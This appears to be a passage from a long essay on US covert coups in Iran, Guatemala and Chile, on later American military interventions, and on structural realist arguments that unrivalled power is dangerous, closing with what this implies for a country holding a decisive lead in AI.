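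O'Rourke dates the first American plan to 1952, under President Truman, but the CIA and British intelligence carried out the joint operation, known as TPAJAX, under Eisenhower. In April 1953 Dulles approved a million dollars to bring down Mosaddegh, according to a secret CIA history that *The New York Times* published in 2000. The money paid for newspaper articles, bribes to members of parliament and hired crowds. Nobody has found a record of Eisenhower's approval, and historians still argue about when and why he gave it.

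The first attempt at the coup failed. On the night of 15 August an officer went to deliver the shah's decree dismissing Mosaddegh, but Mosaddegh's guards were waiting and arrested the officer. The shah fled the country. In Washington, CIA headquarters advised its Tehran station against any further operation that could be traced to the United States, and a senior State Department official told Eisenhower that they would probably have to "snuggle up to Mosadeq". Roosevelt stayed in Tehran and kept working with his Iranian contacts. On 19 August crowds marched through the city, army units joined them, and General Fazlollah Zahedi, whom the CIA had backed, became prime minister. Between 200 and 300 people died.

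Some historians credit Iranians with Mosaddegh's overthrow because Washington had more or less given up by then. Darioush Bayandor, a former Iranian diplomat, argued in 2010 that senior clergy and royalist officers brought about the events of 19 August on their own initiative. Ray Takeyh, of the Council on Foreign Relations, makes a similar case. They are right that many Iranians had turned against Mosaddegh for their own reasons, and that the CIA could not have mobilized the army or the clergy by itself.

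The surviving evidence is not enough to determine how much Roosevelt's network contributed on the last day. According to the State Department's list of its documents on the operation, several of the CIA's cables exist only as transcripts from microfilm that has since disappeared. The 2017 volume leaves out all three of the CIA's official internal histories, and Britain has kept its files closed.

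Even on Bayandor's account, the United States bears a good deal of responsibility. American and British agents had pressed a reluctant shah to sign the decree, paid for months of agitation and hidden Zahedi from the police. The United States may not have brought out the crowds of 19 August, but it had tried to overthrow Mosaddegh four days earlier, and within days of the coup the CIA gave Zahedi's government five million dollars to keep it in office.

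A new oil agreement in 1954 gave American companies a 40 percent share in the consortium that ran Iran's oil industry. The shah ruled with growing severity, helped by a CIA-trained secret police force, until the revolution of 1979. That November, Iranian students seized the American embassy, and they and the new government held 52 Americans for 444 days. The coup led many Iranians to see the shah as a ruler whom foreigners had imposed, but it did not make the revolution inevitable, since he had a quarter of a century to govern differently.

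The US government was slow to admit its part in the 1953 coup in Iran. In 1989 the State Department published a volume of documents on the period that did not mention American or British involvement. The chief outside adviser to the series resigned over the omission, and Congress passed a law in 1991 requiring a reliable record. The CIA first officially released a text acknowledging its role in 2011, according to the National Security Archive's *Iran 1953 State Department Finally Releases Updated Official History* (2017). The State Department published a fuller volume in 2017, but its *Preface* explains that the government withheld ten documents entirely and cut parts of another 120. This was still more than the British government had disclosed, and it happened because Congress and public pressure had created a legal duty to publish.

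### Guatemala, 1954

Jacobo Árbenz won Guatemala's presidential election in 1950 on a promise to turn what he called a semi-feudal economy into a modern capitalist one. His 1952 land reform let the government take unused land from estates of more than 223 acres and give it to peasants. The United Fruit Company, an American corporation, lost 70 percent of its 566,000 acres. The government offered about $600,000 for the first large tract, based on the value the company had declared for tax purposes. The State Department demanded nearly $16 million. Árbenz also legalised the country's communist party and was close to its leader.

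O'Rourke found no direct evidence that Washington acted to protect United Fruit, although the company had lobbied hard and brought Guatemala to its attention. In a telegram, the State Department insisted that officials would worry about communism just as much if no American property were at risk. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles admitted privately that it was "impossible to produce evidence clearly tying the Guatemalan government to Moscow", but was convinced that such a tie must exist. Officials did not think Guatemala was a military threat, but they feared that if it defied the United States and prospered, its neighbours might follow its example.

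Truman approved a plot to overthrow Guatemala's government in 1952 but soon cancelled it because he thought it had been exposed. Eisenhower revived it the next year as PBSUCCESS, with a budget of about $3 million. The CIA trained a small army of exiles and mercenaries under Carlos Castillo Armas, a disaffected colonel, and broadcast false reports of a large rebel army over a radio station that it claimed was inside Guatemala. CIA officers also compiled lists of Guatemalans to assassinate, though the agency's historians found no sign that anyone acted on them.

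Castillo Armas crossed the border in mid-June 1954 with about 480 men. O'Rourke writes that the plan went largely as expected, but it looks closer to a fiasco in the CIA's own history, written by Nicholas Cullather, whom the agency hired in 1992 and allowed to use its secret files. Cullather wrote that the force lost most of its early fights. A garrison of about thirty soldiers stopped one column at the town of Gualán, and police and dock workers beat back another on the coast. Eisenhower sent replacement aircraft after the rebels lost several of theirs. Then Guatemala's army officers refused to go on fighting and told Árbenz to resign, which he did on 27 June.

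Guatemalan officers removed their president because they expected an American invasion if Castillo Armas lost. Months of American threats and propaganda had given them good reason to expect one. American responsibility is clearer here than in Iran, because the rebels would have had no money, aircraft or radio station without the CIA, and nobody has identified a domestic movement strong enough to have won without that support.

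After the coup, CIA officers searched about 150,000 captured documents and found very little evidence of Soviet control. But the historian Piero Gleijeses, who interviewed Árbenz's widow and the communist leader José Manuel Fortuny, showed that communists had shaped the land reform and that Árbenz joined their party in 1957, in exile. His government had been friendlier to communism than American liberals believed, though Dulles had overestimated its ties to Moscow.

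Castillo Armas reversed most of the land reform and took the vote away from illiterate people, who had been most of the electorate. A guard shot him dead in 1957. Rebel officers began an uprising in 1960, and the civil war that followed lasted until 1996. In 1999 a truth commission set up with United Nations help estimated that more than 200,000 people had died or disappeared. It attributed 93 percent of the abuses it documented to state forces and allied paramilitaries, and concluded that the army had committed acts of genocide against Maya communities in the early 1980s.

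Guatemalan officers ordered those massacres nearly thirty years after Árbenz fell, and a different American policy in the 1960s and 1970s might have restrained them. But the United States trained and armed their army for much of the war. In Guatemala in March 1999, President Bill Clinton said that American support for forces that committed such violence had been wrong. The coup also ended an elected government's attempt at peaceful reform, which gave later reformers a reason to think that only armed struggle was left.

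### Chile, 1970 to 1973

The United States first tried to coerce Chile before Salvador Allende's government had done anything. Allende, a Marxist, led a three-way presidential election on 4 September 1970 with a little over 36 percent of the vote, and the Chilean Congress was due to choose between the top two candidates in October. Once in office, he did act against American interests. In July 1971 the Chilean Congress unanimously approved the nationalisation of the copper mines, and Allende's government then ruled that the largest American owners had made so much excess profit that it owed them no compensation.

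The CIA advised in September 1970 that the United States had no vital interests in Chile and that an Allende government would not significantly change the world's military balance. But President Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger worried that an elected Marxist who succeeded might encourage others, including the strong communist parties of Italy and France. In a memorandum that O'Rourke quotes, Kissinger also reminded Nixon that the United States was "strongly on record in support of self-determination" and that breaking this promise by intervening would damage its credibility.

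Most of what people know about the orders comes from a Senate committee under Frank Church that investigated the CIA in 1975. Its work led to the limits Congress later set on covert action. On 15 September 1970 Nixon told Richard Helms, the CIA's director, to keep Allende from taking office. In his notes of the meeting, Helms wrote down ten million dollars, "more if necessary", and an instruction to "make the economy scream". The CIA was to encourage a military coup without telling the State Department or the American ambassador.

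The main obstacle was General René Schneider, the army's commander, who insisted that soldiers should respect the constitution. In October the CIA made 21 contacts with Chilean officers and promised support to those who favoured a coup. It gave three submachine guns to one group that planned to kidnap Schneider. On 22 October another group the agency had also dealt with shot him while trying to kidnap him, and he died three days later. The committee thought the killers had probably not used the American guns. The murder shocked the country, and Congress confirmed Allende by 153 votes to 35.

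Washington then turned to slower methods. The Church Committee found that the CIA spent eight million dollars between the 1970 election and the 1973 coup, much of it on opposition parties and on *El Mercurio*, the leading opposition newspaper. American economic aid fell from 35 million dollars in 1969 to 1.5 million in 1971. New loans from the US government's export bank stopped, while contacts with the Chilean armed forces continued. By 1973 prices were rising several hundred percent a year, truck owners had twice shut down much of the country's transport, and the lower house of Chile's Congress had accused Allende's government of breaking the constitution. On 11 September the armed forces attacked the presidential palace. Allende killed himself inside, and General Augusto Pinochet took power.

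The Senate inquiry found no hard evidence that the United States had directly assisted the coup. It did find that the CIA had received reports of the plotting for months beforehand, and it judged that American conduct since 1970 had probably given Chilean officers the impression that Washington would not object. In a telephone call five days after the coup, which Washington released decades later, Kissinger told Nixon that "we didn't do it" but that the United States had helped to create the conditions.

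O'Rourke codes Chile from 1962 to 1973 as a single successful campaign. Her dataset counts a campaign as successful if the side Washington backed took power, whether or not Washington put it there. The American role in the 1973 coup was similar to the role she considered too small to count in Greece and Argentina, where plotters may have felt bolder because they expected American approval. Chile belongs on her list because of the 1970 plot and the years of secret funding.

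Allende's economic policy and Chile's deep divisions could have led to a military coup without American help. The historian Jonathan Haslam called the outcome "assisted suicide", which probably puts too much of the blame on Allende's government but includes both the domestic and the American causes. The United States bears direct responsibility for the 1970 plot that led to Schneider's death. It also bears some responsibility for the crisis of 1973, though its share is harder to measure.

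The dictatorship killed or abducted more than 3,000 people and tortured tens of thousands. The United States restored credits soon after the coup. In 1976 Pinochet's secret police set off a car bomb in Washington, killing Orlando Letelier, who had been Allende's ambassador to the United States, and an American colleague. By the mid-1980s American policy had changed, and O'Rourke lists a second campaign in Chile, from 1984 to 1989, in which the Reagan administration supported the democratic opposition to Pinochet. Pinochet lost a referendum in 1988 and left the presidency in 1990.

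### The defence that the Soviet Union was worse

Defenders of American power seldom deny these facts. Besides comparing life in the American and Soviet spheres, they argue that a Soviet victory would have been much worse than a mistaken coup, and that officials in 1953 could not have known how weak the communists in Iran or Guatemala were.

Much of O'Rourke's evidence supports this. Nearly three quarters of the entries in her table are offensive or preventive, and the preventive ones began when communists were winning about a fifth of the vote in France and Italy. Many targets were already fighting a civil war in which Moscow had armed the other side. In one eighth of the covert cases, Washington tried to turn an authoritarian state into a democracy.

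Other evidence counts against the defence. The United States backed authoritarian forces in 44 of the 64 covert cases, and at least six times it tried to replace a liberal democracy with an authoritarian government. It also often treated neutrality as hostility, which left the leaders of poor countries with no acceptable way to stay out of the Cold War. John Foster Dulles called neutrality, with rare exceptions, "an immoral and short-sighted conception".

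The hegemonic operations are also hard to explain as a response to the Soviet Union. The United States had invaded or occupied several of its southern neighbours by 1930, long before the Soviet Union could have threatened the Caribbean. O'Rourke traces the hegemonic operations to the Monroe Doctrine of 1823, which warned European powers to stay out of the hemisphere. In her reading, American officials in most of the Latin American cases were defending their country's primacy and described this as anti-communism.

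Jenna Jordan, another contributor to the reviews by Rovner and colleagues, doubts that O'Rourke can separate the two motives. When officials said that a communist government in the Dominican Republic would encourage others, they were using the same reasoning they applied to Vietnam. The history before 1945 is ambiguous too. Franklin Roosevelt renounced intervention in Latin America and kept that promise throughout his twelve years as president, but his successors resumed intervening during the Cold War. The United States evidently did not need a Soviet threat to intervene, but the threat probably made intervention more frequent and easier to justify.

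Anyone who defends the operations as necessary also has to show that they helped. The successes were mostly in weak countries with little effect on the balance of power, while operations against the Soviet bloc failed 87 percent of the time. O'Rourke found that governments that survived an American attempt were more likely to clash with the United States afterwards. She compared them with similar countries that Washington had left alone, to check that older hostility did not explain the result.

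Her dataset covers only American operations, so it cannot show how the Soviet Union compares, and Moscow has never opened its files as fully as Washington has. The comparison still favours the United States in Europe, but it is much less reassuring to a Guatemalan, whose country faced no plausible prospect of Soviet occupation in 1954.

### Attacks across borders since 1979

Robert Wright applies the United Nations Charter to more recent history, leaving Cold War motives aside. In Nonzero in February 2026, he asked readers to imagine a visitor from space who had watched the Earth for fifty years. He asked whether the visitor would obviously expect China to do more damage than the United States with a technology that suddenly gave one country power over the whole planet.

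Wright bases his answer mostly on a count of attacks. He writes that China has not launched a military assault on a sovereign state since it invaded Vietnam in 1979. He argues that the United States has since broken the UN Charter's ban on aggression in Grenada, Panama, Serbia and Iraq, and more recently by attacking Iran from the air in June 2025 and invading Venezuela in January 2026. Outsiders' judgments of the older cases mostly support his view.

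| American action | Main American justification | Judgment from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Invasion of Grenada, 1983 | Protecting American students; a request from neighbouring states | UN General Assembly deplored it, 108 votes to 9 |
| Invasion of Panama, 1989 | Protecting Americans and the canal treaty | UN General Assembly deplored it, 75 votes to 20 |
| Bombing of Serbia, 1999 | Stopping attacks on Kosovo's Albanians | An independent commission called it illegal but legitimate |
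| Invasion of Iraq, 2003 | Enforcing earlier UN resolutions on weapons | UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan called it illegal |
| Strike on Iran's General Qassem Soleimani in Iraq, 2020 | Self-defence against planned attacks | A UN human rights expert called it unlawful |

O'Rourke reports that the State Department had drafted the request for help in Grenada, so the request was less independent than it looked. Wright acknowledges that his list is incomplete. It omits the 1986 bombing of Libya, which the General Assembly condemned, and the arming of Nicaraguan rebels, which the International Court of Justice ruled unlawful the same year.

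His claim about China needs more correction. In 1984 Chinese troops seized hills along the border from Vietnamese forces, and fighting there continued for years. In 1988 the Chinese navy killed 64 Vietnamese in a clash over a reef in the South China Sea. A brawl on the disputed border with India killed 20 Indian soldiers in 2020. These were fights over disputed territory, and none approached the scale of the Iraq War, so Wright's contrast still holds in a weaker form.

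A count of attacks gives very unequal events the same weight. Nineteen Americans died in Grenada, which held elections the following year and now celebrates the date of the invasion as a public holiday. The invasion of Iraq began a war that killed well over a hundred thousand people. Wright also deliberately excludes from his count what governments do inside their own borders, such as China's mass detentions in Xinjiang. But a state that dominated the planet might extend its domestic methods to everyone else, so its treatment of its own citizens is relevant to his visitor's question. He accepts that a Chinese lead would bring dangers of its own.

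The larger difficulty with comparing the United States and China is that they did not have the same opportunities to use force. For most of the period since 1979, China could not have sent an army far beyond its borders, and its neighbours included Russia, India and American allies. China may have attacked less often out of restraint or out of weakness, and we cannot tell which from the record. The United States could reach almost any country and often had no rival willing to stop it. Wright's evidence shows that American dominance would not be obviously safe for countries that opposed Washington. It shows much less about China, because nobody has yet seen how China would behave with a comparable lead.

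## The case that unrivalled power itself is the danger

Structural realists, a school of political scientists, think that a country's position matters more than its values, and that a country nobody can stop becomes a danger to others. So they would not start by asking whether China or the United States makes the more trustworthy leader. Their main evidence is American conduct in the quarter-century after the Soviet Union broke up, when the United States had no rival.

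### What goes wrong when nobody can say no

Kenneth Waltz, who founded the structural realist school, warned in *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000) that "unbalanced power, whoever wields it, is a potential danger to others." He did not think Americans meant harm. He argued that a dominant country believes it acts for peace and justice, but it gets to define those words, and weaker countries may define them differently. Even if it behaves well now, they will worry about how it will behave later.

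In Waltz's account, the Soviet threat had kept American policy steady. Washington needed its allies, so they could count on its protection. Once the threat had gone, policy followed domestic politics and the ambitions of whoever was in office. The United States largely stood aside during three years of war and mass killing in Bosnia. Waltz thinks it acted in 1995 because Senator Robert Dole had made the war an election issue and because American leadership in Europe was at stake. On this view, a country without rivals is capricious and may neglect people as easily as attack them.

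Liberal institutionalists such as Robert Keohane, who think international institutions have an influence of their own, took NATO's survival after the Cold War as evidence for their view. Waltz thought NATO had survived because Washington wanted a hold on European foreign and military policy. In 1991 an American official warned the European members in a letter against forming their own defence positions. President Clinton later promoted NATO's expansion in Milwaukee, Cleveland and Detroit, cities with many voters of East European descent. Waltz predicted that expansion would alienate Russia and push it towards China. But Poles and Czechs had asked to join, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 has made their request look prudent. Some realists, however, blame expansion for the invasion.

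His theory had led him to expect that NATO would fade away after the Cold War. When it didn't, he said he had underestimated "America's folly". That is a weak answer, since folly could explain away almost any fact that does not fit the theory.

*Realism and Restraint* (Mearsheimer 2019) attributes intervention to liberal beliefs rather than folly. Liberals believe that all people have the same basic rights, and some government is always violating them, so a liberal state always has a reason to intervene. Liberals also tend to think that democracies do not fight one another, so they see spreading democracy as a route to peace. A liberal state facing a strong rival cannot safely act on these beliefs. When the rival disappears, the state sets out to remake other countries, and it usually fails because people want to run their own affairs more than they want a foreigner's version of good government.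 Mearsheimer thinks liberal elites are almost unable to stop themselves, though he allows that they might learn from repeated failure.

Mearsheimer's own account of the Cold War is a problem for this argument. He writes that Washington interfered in nearly every country whose politics moved to the left. The operations in Iran, Guatemala and Chile all took place while the Soviet Union was a powerful rival, and it did not protect those countries. If a rival does restrain the stronger country, the effect must be narrower, perhaps on whether that country can openly invade.

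Nuno Monteiro's 2011 article *Unrest Assured* divides other countries into major powers, which can deter the sole great power, and minor powers, which cannot. In practice the major powers are the ones with nuclear weapons. During the Cold War, a small state in a dispute with one superpower could turn to the other for protection, and the dispute then became one between the superpowers. With only one great power, a small state has no such protector. If it opposes the United States, it can give in or arm itself, and if it seeks nuclear weapons, it gives Washington a reason to attack before it has them.

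Monteiro argues that this can happen even if the United States only wants to keep things as they are, because the small state cannot be sure of that and may arm just in case. He expects more wars if the sole great power tries to change things in its own favour, as he thinks the United States did in the Middle East between 2001 and 2005. He also argues that if the United States withdrew from the world, other powers would be more likely to fight one another.

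### Monteiro's count of years at war

Monteiro found that the United States was at war in 13 of the 22 years after 1989: 1991 (Kuwait), 1999 (Kosovo) and every year from 2001 to 2011 (Afghanistan, and for much of that time Iraq). He counted 46 years at war since the country's founding, which leaves 33 for the two centuries before the Cold War ended. The share of years at war therefore rose from about 15 percent to 59 percent.

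He also compares the period with the Cold War, when great powers spent only 16 percent of their years at war. But that figure averages the United States with the Soviet Union, which together fought for 14 of a combined 88 years. Korea and Vietnam seem to account for 13 of those years, all American, which would put the United States alone at about 30 percent. So the American share still roughly doubled after 1989.

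Monteiro would still have counted 13 years if the Iraq War had never happened, because the war in Afghanistan covered the same years. The Afghan war began as a response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, with wide international support, so it is poor evidence that unrivalled power turns a country into an aggressor. It better supports the claim that such a country can go on fighting for two decades without having to win.

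William Wohlforth (2012), in *Article Review 17*, praised Monteiro's theory but rejected his measure as a convoluted way of referring to Iraq and Afghanistan. He pointed out that the years since 1990 had been the most peaceful since the seventeenth century, whether judged by the number of wars, the number of people killed or a person's chance of dying in organised violence. He added that the two long fights against insurgents accounted for more than nine tenths of the casualties and costs of American wars since 1990, which a theory about wars between states does not easily explain.

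Wohlforth and Monteiro can both be right, because Wohlforth measures how violent the world was and Monteiro measures how often the strongest country fought. Wohlforth's figures are more useful for judging whether a world with one leader is better than a world with several, while Monteiro's matter more to a small country that expects to quarrel with Washington.

### Kuwait and Kosovo

Iraq invaded and annexed Kuwait in August 1990. That November the UN Security Council voted 12 to 2 to let member states use "all necessary means" if Iraq had not left by 15 January. Washington pressed hard for the votes. When Yemen voted against, an American diplomat told its ambassador that it would be the most expensive "no" he ever cast, and the United States soon cut about 70 million dollars in aid. But more than thirty countries joined the coalition, including several Arab governments, and allies paid about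 54 billion of the war's 61 billion dollars.

The coalition lost very few soldiers in freeing Kuwait. *Theory of Unipolar Politics* (Monteiro, 2014) puts American combat deaths at 148. President George H. W. Bush then ended the war. He and his adviser Brent Scowcroft later wrote that marching on Baghdad would have exceeded the UN mandate, broken up the coalition and left Americans occupying a hostile country. The United States showed restraint while holding an enormous military lead. But the Soviet Union still existed and could have vetoed the UN resolution authorizing force, so Washington had needed its consent.

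By 1999 Russia was much weaker. Serbian forces were attacking the Albanian majority in Kosovo, then a province of Serbia. Russia and China would have vetoed any UN Security Council resolution authorising force, so NATO's 19 members agreed to act without one and bombed Serbia for 78 days. When Russia asked the Council to demand a halt, only China and Namibia voted with it. Serbian troops withdrew in June, and most of the more than 800,000 Albanians who had fled or been driven out went home. Human Rights Watch estimated that NATO bombs had killed about 500 civilians. American aircraft also hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. Washington called it a targeting mistake.

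The National Interest's *American Ascendancy*, published shortly after the Kosovo war, described American behaviour during the 1990s as mostly tactful. But it noted that Kosovo had set a precedent many other sovereign states had reason to fear, because NATO had enforced a Western norm about how governments may treat their own people. Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, cited Kosovo in 2014 to justify taking Crimea from Ukraine. The Kosovo campaign is a mild example of what structural realists fear, since it had a strong moral case and the consent of every NATO member, but the countries that objected still had no means of stopping it.

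### Treaties the United States could do without

The United States also turned down several agreements that most other governments wanted. In 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that spared developing countries from binding cuts. Clinton's government signed the Kyoto Protocol, which limited only rich countries' greenhouse gas emissions, but never sent it to the Senate. George W. Bush rejected the treaty in March 2001, when the United States produced about a quarter of the world's carbon dioxide, and it took effect without the United States in 2005.

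The International Criminal Court tries people for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. Clinton signed its founding treaty in his last weeks in office, and in May 2002 the Bush administration told the UN that it would not ratify. Congress then passed a law allowing the president to use "all means necessary" to free Americans held by the court. The United States also persuaded about a hundred governments to promise not to hand Americans over to the court, and suspended military aid to some that refused.

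In December 2001 Bush gave six months' notice that the United States would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, as its terms allowed. Since 1972 the treaty had limited defences against nuclear missiles so that neither side could hope to survive a war. Putin called the decision a mistake but did little at first because Russia could not afford to. In 2018 he presented new nuclear weapons as Russia's answer.

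The missile treaty fits the structural argument best, since the Soviet Union had been strong enough to punish an American withdrawal and Russia in 2001 was not. The other two cases fit less well. Two thirds of the Senate must approve a treaty, and the Senate kept the United States out of the League of Nations in 1920, when the country was far from unrivalled. In 1997, senators considering Kyoto were mostly worried about competition from China and India. Domestic politics would probably have kept the United States out of Kyoto even in a world with two great powers, though Washington might have worried more about how that looked.

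### The road to war in Iraq

After the Gulf War, UN inspectors destroyed most of Iraq's chemical weapons, but they left in December 1998, just before American and British aircraft bombed the country, and Iraq did not let them return. In October 2002 American intelligence agencies concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme, though the State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed about the nuclear programme. Congress authorised the use of force that month, by 296 votes to 133 in the House and 77 to 23 in the Senate.

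At first the Security Council went along with the United States. In November all fifteen members voted for Resolution 1441, which gave Iraq a final chance to disarm and threatened "serious consequences". American diplomats assured the others that it contained no automatic trigger for war. Inspectors led by the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix returned to Iraq and carried out about 700 inspections. They found a few empty chemical warheads and some missiles that flew further than the UN allowed, but no stocks of banned weapons. Iraq began to destroy the missiles.

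On 5 February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell told the UN Security Council that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. The claim came mainly from an Iraqi defector in Germany, codenamed Curveball. The CIA had never questioned him, and in 2011 he admitted that he had made it up. In March 2003 the head of the UN's nuclear agency reported that documents about Iraq buying uranium from Niger were fakes.

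Britain wanted a second resolution that plainly authorised war, largely because its prime minister, Tony Blair, needed one for political reasons at home. The resolution required nine votes and no veto, and only Spain and Bulgaria supported the main sponsors, the United States and Britain. Angola, Cameroon, Chile, Guinea, Mexico and Pakistan were undecided, and the resolution could not reach nine votes without most of them. According to a memo leaked by a British translator, the US National Security Agency asked its British counterpart for help in spying on these six countries. Mexico sold most of its exports to the United States, and Chile was waiting for Washington to sign a trade agreement, but neither agreed to support the resolution. On 10 March the French president, Jacques Chirac, said that France would vote no whatever the circumstances. The sponsors gave up a week later, and the invasion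 began on 20 March.

Germany and Canada also refused to take part. Turkey's parliament, by a handful of votes, declined to let about 60,000 American soldiers cross its territory, although the United States had offered Turkey billions of dollars. Britain sent some 45,000 troops, and Australia and Poland sent small contingents.

In 1950, French objections to German rearmament changed American policy. The allies who refused to support the invasion of Iraq in 2003 were as firm and had more public support. Their refusal changed the invasion route and left the United States with most of the bill, but it did not change the decision to invade. This is the strongest evidence in the period for the structural view, because the same kind of objection from France failed once the United States no longer needed French support.

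### What the Iraq war did

After the invasion, Washington sent more than a thousand specialists, the Iraq Survey Group, to look for the weapons. The group reported in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile and ended its nuclear programme in 1991, though Saddam Hussein had hoped to start again when sanctions ended. American soldiers later came across thousands of corroded chemical shells, all made before 1991. Other countries' intelligence services had also suspected that Iraq was hiding something, so the error was partly honest. But the Senate intelligence committee found in 2004 that most of the main judgments in the prewar estimate overstated the evidence or were not supported by it.

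Baghdad fell in three weeks. In May 2003 the occupation authority dissolved the Iraqi army and barred senior members of the ruling party from public jobs, leaving several hundred thousand trained men without pay. An insurgency followed, then a civil war between Sunni and Shia militias that was worst in 2006 and 2007. American troops left in December 2011 and came back in 2014, after the Islamic State, or ISIS, captured Mosul. The Moscow Times' *Russia and Hamas Didn't End the Post-Soviet Age of Peace* (2024) blames the Iraq war for emboldening Iran, enabling the rise of ISIS and helping to pull Syria apart. The first two effects are hard to dispute, but Syria's war began with its own uprising in 2011, and ISIS then made it worse.

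Nobody knows how many Iraqis died. Iraq Body Count adds up civilian deaths reported by the press, morgues and officials, which misses deaths that nobody recorded. Researchers have also estimated national totals by interviewing families. The World Health Organization and the Iraqi government ran one of these surveys, Gilbert Burnham and colleagues published another in *The Lancet* in 2006, and Amy Hagopian and colleagues published a third in *PLOS Medicine* in 2013. Brown University's Costs of War project combined counts of civilians and fighters, and covers the longest period of these sources.

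| Source | What it measures | Period | Deaths (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq Body Count | Recorded violent deaths of civilians | 2003 to early 2013 | 112,000 to 122,000 |
| WHO and Iraqi government | All violent deaths | 2003 to mid-2006 | 151,000 (104,000 to 223,000) |
| Burnham and colleagues | Deaths beyond the pre-war rate | 2003 to mid-2006 | 655,000 (393,000 to 943,000) |
| Hagopian and colleagues | Deaths beyond the pre-war rate | 2003 to 2011 | 405,000 (48,000 to 751,000) |
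| Costs of War | Civilians and fighters killed by violence | 2003 to 2023 | 281,000 to 315,000 |

The figure from Burnham and colleagues is the outlier. The larger WHO survey found about a quarter as many violent deaths over nearly the same months, and an American association of pollsters censured Burnham for not disclosing the study's methods. The most reasonable estimate seems to be several hundred thousand deaths, including those from disease and the lack of working hospitals. Nearly 4,500 American and 179 British service members also died.

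Before the Iraq war, a White House official guessed that it would cost 50 to 60 billion dollars. The Congressional Research Service put the cost at 815 billion by 2014. Costs of War, which also counts interest, the later fighting in Syria and veterans' care until 2050, estimates about 2.9 trillion.

The United States faced no formal penalty for invading Iraq. It could veto any Security Council resolution against itself, and nobody proposed sanctions. In May 2003 the Council voted 14 to 0 to recognise the United States and Britain as occupying powers, with France, Germany and Russia in favour. The International Criminal Court had no authority over American leaders. The consequences came from Iraqis who fought back and, later, from American voters, who re-elected Bush in 2004 but gave his opponents control of Congress in 2006.

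### Why nobody balanced against the United States

Waltz expected other powers to arm or form alliances until they could restrain the United States. Stephen Brooks and Wohlforth (2002), in *American Primacy in Perspective*, explained why they were not doing so. The United States has oceans on two sides, so it frightens other powers less than Napoleon's France frightened its neighbours. China, Russia, Japan and Germany live close to one another, and any of them that armed heavily would alarm the others first. Past coalitions had stopped states from becoming dominant, but none had ever brought down a state that already was. Most major powers had been cutting military spending as a share of their economies since 1995. Wohlforth (1999), in *The Stability of a Unipolar World*, had argued that a world with a single dominant power would be durable and peaceful, and that its main danger was American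 withdrawal.

Brooks and Wohlforth were right about the first two decades. Waltz had named the European Union, Japan and China as the most likely counterweights, and only China became one, through economic growth rather than an alliance. In *The Myth of Multipolarity* (2023), Brooks and Wohlforth maintained that the United States was less dominant but still safely on top. A reply published by CISSM, a security research centre at the University of Maryland, called unipolarity "an artifact of the past".

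But the absence of balancing does not refute the charge that unchecked power is dangerous, and may even support it. In 2002 Brooks and Wohlforth wrote that great powers had usually held back because they lacked strength or feared a coalition, and that neither limit applied to the United States. They accepted that it could now act as a "global bully", but advised against it because a country that ignores others today will find fewer helpers later. The Bush administration invaded Iraq the following year, so sound advice about long-term interests did little to replace the restraint a rival would have imposed.

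### Whether Iraq was one administration's mistake

Perhaps the structure of world politics had little to do with the Iraq war, and a particular president with particular advisers made a terrible decision after a terrorist attack. Al Gore, who narrowly lost to Bush in 2000, spoke against the coming war in September 2002. Scowcroft, who had helped the elder Bush stop short of Baghdad, also opposed it. In *Unipolarity, State Behavior, and Systemic Consequences*, Ikenberry, Michael Mastanduno and Wohlforth (2009) asked whether American policy after 2001 reflected the Bush administration or the distribution of power. They thought the distribution of power could be part of an explanation but was seldom all of it.

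Other evidence suggests that the Iraq war was not due to Bush alone. In 1998 Congress passed a law making Saddam Hussein's removal official policy, and Clinton signed it. Twenty-nine of the fifty Democrats in the Senate voted to authorise the war. Frank Harvey, a Canadian political scientist, has argued that a President Gore would probably have fought it too, though nobody can test that.

Barack Obama, who had opposed the Iraq war, became president in 2009. In *The Great Delusion*, Mearsheimer writes that Obama's doubts about remaking other countries mattered little for how his administration acted. In 2011 the Security Council authorised force to protect civilians in Libya, and NATO kept bombing until rebels had overthrown Muammar Gaddafi. Russia and China, which had abstained, felt deceived and later vetoed resolutions on Syria. Libya fell into years of militia rule. But in 2013 Obama decided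 not to bomb Syria after its government used chemical weapons, and he never sent a large army to overthrow anyone.

Wohlforth says that America's lead in power permitted the interventions but did not dictate them, and he notes that after Korea and Vietnam Americans learned to avoid large ground wars for a time. His view seems right about any single decision. The worry about unrivalled power is that a country that holds its lead for decades will have many leaders, and other countries will have to live with the worst of them.

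### The same freedom used for good

In his State of the Union address on 28 January 2003, Bush claimed that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa. He also asked Congress for 15 billion dollars over five years to fight AIDS, mostly in Africa, where some 30 million people had the virus and about 50,000 were receiving treatment. Congress approved the President's Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief, or PEPFAR, that May. It became the largest programme any country has run against a single disease. It has spent more than 100 billion dollars so far, and the State Department credits it with saving about 25 million lives.

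The official total depends on a model of what would have happened without the programme. Eran Bendavid and Jay Bhattacharya (2009) independently compared twelve African countries that received most of the early money with 29 that did not, and estimated that the programme had prevented about 1.2 million deaths by 2007. Even that smaller figure exceeds any of the estimates for deaths in Iraq. People who count only wars and broken treaties therefore leave out one of the best things any government has done for foreigners.

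PEPFAR shows that a country with no rival may use its freedom generously, but not that the lack of a rival made the programme possible, since the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to eradicate smallpox during the Cold War. The recipients also had no power over the programme. For several years Congress required that a third of the prevention money go to promoting abstinence and fidelity, whatever African health ministries thought. In January 2025 President Trump froze foreign aid, and clinics in several countries closed or turned patients away before officials issued a partial exemption. Waltz's account, in which the use of power depends on domestic impulse, explains the aid and its interruption equally well.

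### What this view predicts for AI

If the structural view is correct, a very large lead in AI would be dangerous in American, Chinese or any other hands. Russia and China are safe from American invasion because they have nuclear weapons. Monteiro's theory suggests that AI capable of neutralising those weapons would put both countries in the same category as Iraq in 2003. However, he limits the theory to worlds in which other states keep some freedom of action, so applying it to a state that controls everyone means extending his reasoning without knowing whether it holds.

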